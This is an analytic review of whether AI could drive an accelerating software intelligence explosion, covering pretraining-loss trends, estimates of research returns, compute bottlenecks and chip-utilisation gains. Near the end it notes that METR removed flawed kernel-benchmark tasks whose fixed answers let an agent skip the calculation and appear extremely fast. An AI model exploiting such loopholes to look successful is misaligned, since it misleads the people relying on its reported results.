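OpenAI has released a measure that doesn't depend on surveys or on how people time a task. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which shows how well each one predicts text it has never seen. The text in this case is code from OpenAI's own codebase. Its measure, log-perplexity, is based on the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

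log-perplexity = − average of log p

A lower number means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving well-known open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

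In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The acceleration is more striking because the loss should fall more slowly as it nears its minimum, which is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable.

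OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) explains in more detail how this could have happened without much help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply the ideas its staff had saved up and use compute that earlier training runs had left idle.

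The record supports this account. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Any recovery looks dramatic compared with such a slow period. If the delay and the recovery were parts of one episode, averaging over both makes more sense. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the rate of the slow period alone.

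The measurements may also be flawed. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test data are limited. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokens are longer and OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the acceleration.

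Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. OpenAI's models therefore improved a great deal while their loss hardly moved, mainly through reinforcement learning after pretraining. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

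OpenAI gives AI much less credit for its progress than METR does for Anthropic's, but the two estimates cover different things. OpenAI was explaining improvements in pretraining over all of 2026, many of which came from research that began years earlier. METR was estimating what sustained Anthropic's progress on a broad set of benchmarks in October. Both estimates could be right, particularly if AI helps more with the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining.

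Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, as it has in mathematics, because researchers in both fields have often missed simple ideas for years. gw attributes the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to a backlog of human research and idle compute. If the loss keeps falling at the same rate after both are used up, that explanation will no longer be enough.

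## Whether new ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply

Once AI does all the research at a company, each improvement to the AI's software strengthens the AI workforce but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress accelerates only if the workforce gets stronger faster than new ideas get harder to find.

The concern that new ideas get harder to find comes largely from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms and found that research effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. For example, keeping up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, took more than 18 times as many researchers when they wrote as it had in the early 1970s. AI research has used up easy gains too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli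 (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped but can't be discovered again.

Moore's law also shows why harder ideas don't rule out acceleration. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for about 45 years, it doubled about 22 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. The industry had to keep hiring because people did the research. If chips had done it instead, and a chip twice as dense had done twice as much, progress would have kept accelerating.

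### The growth model

Most analyses of this question use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. Researchers usually measure A by algorithmic efficiency.

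The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

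growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve. A team that took one year to double the quality of its software would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company can't get more chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find:

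change in growth rate with each doubling of A = 2^λ / 2^β = 2^(λ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is 1, software keeps doubling at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

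The link between A and E is less certain when better software makes AI researchers smarter instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of training is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the history of human research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain how to do this without knowing λ and β separately. If software has improved at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas. That means λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so:

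r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

In other words, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models they get 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and for computer vision 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

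Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each area. This gives more weight to productive researchers, but it misses ideas from outside the area. For example, many language models add a layer's input back to its output, a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision. Their measure of results is also crude, because they had only an average rate of software progress for each area and had to assume that progress had been constant.

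They also tried measuring effort inside one company. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, because it takes about two-thirds of the money spent on research. With growth rates in natural logarithms, the calculation is:

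r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. With the same data, r falls above or below the threshold depending on whether compute counts as research effort. Leaving compute out credits researchers with progress that extra chips helped them make. If compute is included, a growing AI workforce might run short of chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) get opposite answers about this risk from two versions of their model.

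Computer chess has better data on results, because researchers can run old and new versions of a program and compare how much computation each needs to play equally well. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of 0.83, a little below the threshold of 1. But it is still hard to decide whose effort to count, from only the few people who work on the best chess engines to everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group can grow much faster. Erdil and colleagues add that, in many fields, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than ignoring effort altogether, which is a reason to be cautious about every estimate of r, including those above 1.

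Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, uses a more relevant measure of results. Most earlier work measured the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year for open models. Tadepalli combines this with three slower estimates from training to get 2.5-fold a year, and compares that with staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

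### What r means in months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. The averages for the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the current pace. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

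4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

In the accelerating case, software would double in quality nine times in about 17 months, making it about 500 times better. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If each doubling still took 4.5 months, software would be only 14 times better after 17 months, and nine doublings would take more than 40 months.

The table shows how much r affects the time needed for a thousandfold improvement in software, or about ten doublings, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and β is 1.

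| r | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 years |
| 0.8 | 7.6 years |
| 1.0 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 10 months |

All these values fall within the interval for reinforcement learning, and all but the lowest fall within the one for computer vision. The existing estimates of r are therefore compatible with a step that takes less than a year, several years or even decades.

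Another weakness of the 17-month figure is that it assumes a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Naam criticised this assumption, which treats researchers as if they never duplicated work and also made each other more productive. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is still about right, because the data allow a more precise estimate of the ratio than of either number alone. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, r would stay the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster.

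The equation also can't hold for long. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, at which point software would be infinitely good. They accept that the model breaks down before then, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The equation leaves out the time between rounds of research, which Ord examines in detail. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in this example.

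The example is cautious in one respect, though, because it assumes that progress starts at today's pace, without the initial jump in research effort that Aschenbrenner expects. If that jump made the first doubling ten times faster, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, and even an r of 0.8 would bring a thousandfold improvement in about nine months. Genewein and colleagues expect research to keep getting harder, but they think it would take a strong assumption to conclude that hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would make almost no difference.

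### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Full automation is still some way off, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback loop is while people still do part of the research. They describe each link in the loop with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, the product has to be greater than 1:

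(algorithms gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithms) > 1

They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points, an elasticity of 6.5 in their units. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. If it does, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points and roughly doubles research productivity, which is just enough to keep progress from slowing.

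Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs. That is much closer to the threshold than Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak.

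The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it relies on a staff survey and counts only the gain in each person's own work. Kwa's estimate of 2.8 times would give less than 7%. But an average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of those four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising lately and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

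The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain a year, but cite estimates ranging from 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scales to tenfold for all stages of development. If research inputs still tripled each year, a 2.5-fold gain would raise the threshold to about 18%, while a tenfold gain would lower it to about 7%, which a return of 9% would exceed. Research inputs may now be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

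The calculation is therefore more useful for tracking the loop than for showing that the loop is still too weak. A company could repeat it with each new model by measuring how much more research its staff complete with that model than with the old one.

### Gains that needed more compute

Estimates of r may be too high because algorithms and compute improved together. If some of the gains in efficiency came from larger training runs, a study that attributes all of them to researchers will overstate what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

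One study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

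They found that much of the rest depends on scale. When they compared transformers with LSTMs, an earlier type of network common in language models, the transformer needed about eight times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they could account for made training only about 2.6 times more efficient over 11 years.

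If we counted only that remainder as progress that doesn't need more compute, and used Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, r would be close to 0.1. This is an extreme case, and it compares 11 years of progress with a more recent period of unusually fast hiring. The largest models in the experiments also had only 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier models rely on a very long extrapolation.

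Cunningham and colleagues use a simple equation to show what could go wrong on a fixed stock of chips:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute available for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers might then invent far better algorithms that nobody could use until more chips arrived.

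But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of them, as academics with small budgets already do. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson gives a reason to doubt that this would be easy. His team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test.

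A company that automated its research would keep its existing gains, since its chips would be as powerful as before. It would lose only the further gains from larger training runs. That would probably put r below the historical estimates, but nobody knows by how much. Tadepalli's central estimates are so close to 1 that even a small correction could turn acceleration into a slowdown.

### Gains that the estimates leave out

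Most estimates of r measure progress in pretraining, which may make them too low because they miss improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use. A study of pretraining alone would count none of o3's large gain over GPT-4o, for example. If efficiency across all stages of development has improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort has grown as fast as people think, r would be about twice as high. But some of the extra progress may also have depended on growing compute, which would lower r, so the two corrections could partly cancel out.

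Ho and Whitfill point out that their measures of research effort may also be too narrow, because AI companies use ideas from universities. The number of researchers and the supply of compute have probably grown more slowly at universities. Including universities would therefore lower the measured growth in total research effort, so the same progress would imply a higher r.

The standard model also treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, a more capable AI may add much more to research than more copies would. But Ho and Whitfill note that if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have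 grown much more slowly, which would lower r.

Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency determines how much work a given number of chips can do on the tasks AI has taken over, and capability determines what share of research tasks AI can do at all. Both have to improve quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating, because without capability gains the remaining human tasks limit the pace, and without efficiency gains the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

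Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency, but its 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1.

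In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, both returns were above 1. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on noisy data and on the ranges chosen for each input. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, never reaches full automation, and makes little allowance for AI developing better research judgement than any human has.

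A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. How fast efficiency improved was also by far the largest source of uncertainty. Progress never kept accelerating in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but it did in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improved fastest.

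## Whether AI research can speed up without more computing power for experiments

Estimates of r describe what happens as the research workforce grows, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company went from a thousand researchers to a million without adding chips, each would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. This shortage could limit the speed of research however many researchers there are, a limit known as a compute bottleneck.

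Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024, and the rest for experiments. Suppose a company divides its compute the same way and does one large training run a year. Its experimental compute would be enough for nine more runs of that size, 900 runs a hundredth of the size, or 900,000 runs a hundred-thousandth of the size. A million AI researchers would average less than one of the smallest runs each per year. Cancelling the large run would add only a ninth to the compute for experiments.

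### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A taxi firm with ten cars gains little from hiring its hundredth driver. The usual way to put a number on this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. With today's labour and compute both set to 1 and given equal weight, it is:

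research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how well labour can replace compute. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and adding labour can speed up research without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute caps the speed of research. If σ is exactly 1, there is no cap, but speed rises only with the square root of labour. The table shows how many times faster research becomes if labour grows and compute stays at 1.

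| Labour and compute are | σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |
| On the borderline | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| Mild complements | 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Stronger complements | 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Perfect complements | 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tom Davidson discusses the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He quotes an Epoch AI argument based on American manufacturing, where one study estimated σ at 0.7. That is close to the value in the fourth row, at which research on today's chips could never go even six times as fast. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up would then require more compute.

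The result also depends on weighting labour and compute equally. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight. In the borderline case, a thousandfold increase in labour then makes research ten times faster, instead of 32 times. The heavier weight on compute also cuts r to a third of its estimated value, because most of the input to research no longer grows as the software improves. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the very top of its interval stays above 1. A shortage of compute could therefore stop the loop from sustaining itself even if it imposed no ceiling. The initial tenfold speed-up would still happen, and it might last long enough to matter.

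### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ from the slope of the relationship between compute per employee and the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

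In the simpler version of the model, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. By this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, even more so than in the top row of the table.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so it measures the supply of experiments as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with more researchers. Here σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this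 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

Neither estimate is solid. The first falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, with an error large enough to include values below 1. It falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. A value of 0.89 means the inputs are complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar to their main one.

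The second estimate has a more basic problem. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Using a different constant wouldn't change the answer, but they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

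The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, better algorithms won't remove the limit by themselves, as Chan and colleagues point out. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. A company can then repeat last year's experiments with half the compute, but its next largest training run also gets twice as much out of the same chips. If an experiment has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of that run to be informative, the company can run only as many experiments as before.

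### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power probably won't limit progress until late in a software intelligence explosion. He argues that researchers need experiments, and that better software lets them run each experiment with less computing power. He also argues against the objection that only near-frontier experiments count. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

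This argument has some force, but less than it seems to. The leading developers' compute has recently grown about fourfold a year while their training runs grew about fivefold, so the number of frontier-scale experiments they could run fell far less than the world total suggests. At those rates it would still have fallen by about two-thirds in five years, which is hard to reconcile with researchers and compute being perfect complements. However, larger training runs may have hidden a slowdown in discovery, because the transformer's advantage over earlier architectures grows with scale.

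Researchers could also run smaller experiments and get better at predicting how full-size ones will turn out. Developers already do this, with mixed results. In 2020, a group at OpenAI used small models to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. Two years later, DeepMind found that OpenAI's method called for too little data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two methods are about equally efficient at the sizes OpenAI tested, but that by 2023 the correction was worth a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at the frontier. Part of the original error came from the small size of the models, and part from technical choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. More careful researchers might have caught the second part without more chips, which supports Davidson. The example also shows that an error in a plausible extrapolation can go unnoticed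 for two years.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence that AI can choose better experiments. AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight research problems, including choosing data for pretraining and fine-tuning existing models. They decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI system wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

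For a company whose experiments resembled these, using such a model would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for research. The multiplier for frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held for another year, the multiplier would grow 16-fold, far more than a company could gain by waiting a year for new chips.

I would be a mistake to extend that trend very far.

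The tasks give quick, clear feedback and fit on one chip, whereas frontier research often has neither advantage. The models' final scores relative to the experts have also doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn's results therefore show AI reaching a good answer with fewer experiments much more clearly than they show it finding better answers than experts can.

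Weaker agents seem to run out of good ideas before they run out of compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeat eight research projects on more powerful chips. An automated reviewer scored the resulting papers slightly lower than the originals, 4.26 compared with 4.51, and experiment design appeared to be the limit. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but stalled once combined spending on AI labour and chips reached a few thousand dollars. A compute bottleneck would matter more for AI researchers who always had another good idea to test.

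Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the formula above, doubling labour makes research 1.46 times as fast in the top row of the table and 1.38 times as fast in the fourth, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data. With a thousand times the labour, research is 266 times as fast in the top row and 4.9 times as fast in the fourth. This is an equally good reason to distrust Epoch's borrowed figure and Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic estimate.

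The manufacturing studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers could become smarter and faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better judgement could speed up research much more than extra staff could with the same chips.

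Davidson estimates that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up software progress at least tenfold. For that range, the table shows a thousandfold increase in labour making research 10 to 32 times faster. In 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. He also thinks r is comfortably high enough for an explosion in the borderline case, but Ho and Whitfill's adjustment contradicts this. Even if labour and compute aren't complements, the outcome still depends on how heavily compute should be weighted.

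### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are least reliable for methods whose benefits grow with scale. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, examines these methods in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Besides the transformer, his main example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a network uses only some of its parts for each token. Gundlach and colleagues credited it with a fixed twofold gain in efficiency. Tillman cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The two studies' estimates differ, but in both the gain increases with compute.

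Tillman cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps in small training runs but does harm in large enough ones. A million AI researchers with very little computing power each could therefore find many improvements that disappear at full scale, while undervaluing the few that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better, which researchers would reject if they tested them only on small models.

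Tillman adds that large experiments make good ideas easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat the older LSTM networks, so recognising its promise would take little skill. Researchers limited to small tests need better judgement, because a good idea's advantage is harder to see in them.

But small tests may be enough to identify a better method, even if they give only a faint sign of its eventual benefit. The transformer already had an eightfold advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons. A test using a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's training computation would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which lies between the sizes at which the two mixture-of-experts studies found large gains. Tests of that size would have revealed the two biggest known advances in network design, even if they didn't accurately predict how large the gains would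 become. Finding such methods on a fixed stock of chips therefore looks feasible. The harder part would be deciding which of many promising candidates to test at large scale.

Tillman thinks scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. He calculated from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, compared with about every seven months as they actually grew. This suggests that progress would be slower with fixed compute. But each increase in scale may also make a new set of algorithms useful. If AI takes over research after a huge expansion of compute, many of those algorithms might still be undiscovered.

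### Experiments that could decide the question

AI companies have the most useful evidence. They know how large their experiments were, which ones led to improvements in the next model, and how often a small-scale result held up in the main run. If useful experiments stayed about the same size while the main runs grew, Whitfill and Wu's optimistic version would be closer to the truth. If useful experiments grew in step with the main runs, that would favour the pessimistic version, though less decisively, since companies may run larger experiments just because they can afford them.

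Ho and Whitfill propose a trial that would avoid this problem. A company would randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and measure how much each group improved the software. If researchers with a tenth of the usual compute found nearly as many improvements, compute would be a weak constraint. A second set of experiments would test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in larger ones.

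Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute to measure directly how well one replaces the other. Doing this with human researchers would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents instead. Agents would also let a company increase labour a hundredfold or more, well beyond the range of the historical data. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be informed guesses about small changes, so they would be of little use for predicting the effect of a millionfold increase in labour.

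A trial that used only small models could still fail to test the main point of disagreement. The company would have to repeat it with larger target models and see whether the groups with little compute fell further behind. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

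## Whether AI can get more out of existing chips and speed up the supply of new ones

A company that is short of chips for experiments can make better use of the ones it has or try to get new ones sooner. AI already helps with both. Using installed chips better produces gains within days or weeks, but those gains soon reach a limit. New chips could bring much larger gains but take a long time to arrive.

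### Where the capacity goes

A chip reaches its advertised speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed that goes into useful work. Much of the lost speed comes from arithmetic units finishing one calculation and then waiting for the next numbers to arrive from memory. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the faster chips wait for the slowest. Poor scheduling leaves some chips idle. When a chip fails during a run, the operators often have to go back to the last saved version of the model and repeat the work done since.

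These losses multiply. Suppose idle time and failures cost a chip 10% of its hours. It then spends 20% of the remaining time waiting for other chips, and reaches 55% of its peak speed when it is computing:

utilisation = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.55 ≈ 0.40

A chip at 40% utilisation would do 2.5 times as much work if it ran at its peak all the time. Removing a single loss would achieve much less. For example, perfect scheduling with no failures would raise utilisation only from 40% to 44%.

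Perfect utilisation would give a 2.5-fold gain, or about 1.3 doublings. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, ordinary progress produces the same gain in about six months. On a fixed stock of chips, perfect utilisation would therefore cut the time needed for a thousandfold improvement from about 45 months to 39.

The limit can be higher for chips that generate text. They have to fetch much of the model from memory for each step, which leaves many arithmetic units idle. A chip at 10% utilisation could in principle do ten times as much work, though the speed of its memory would usually keep the gain well below that. Developers can also raise a chip's peak speed by using less precise numbers. Many recent chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but this is useful only if the model still works well despite the rounding.

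### What AI has gained on installed chips

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a well-documented early case, language models propose changes to a program and automated tests score each new version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method only works where a computer can score the result, but it suits chip efficiency because speed is easy to measure.

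Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post announcing the system, gives results from Google's own operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one of Gemini's kernels, small programs that carry out mathematical operations on a chip, 23% faster, which cut the models' training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that.

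These gains are small compared with the growth in hardware. At its recent pace, the world's stock of AI chips grows by 0.7% in just over two days. The labour saved may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, which makes it worthwhile to optimise many kernels that engineers would have left alone.

METR found larger gains on individual kernels. According to *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, its agent, running o3-mini and other models, made them 1.81 times as fast on average, for about $20 each. METR first had to remove 45 poor tasks from the benchmark. Some had an answer that never changed, so an agent could skip the calculation and appear extremely fast. For example, one task turned a list of numbers into probabilities and took their average. Because the probabilities add up to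 1, the average depends only on the length of the list.

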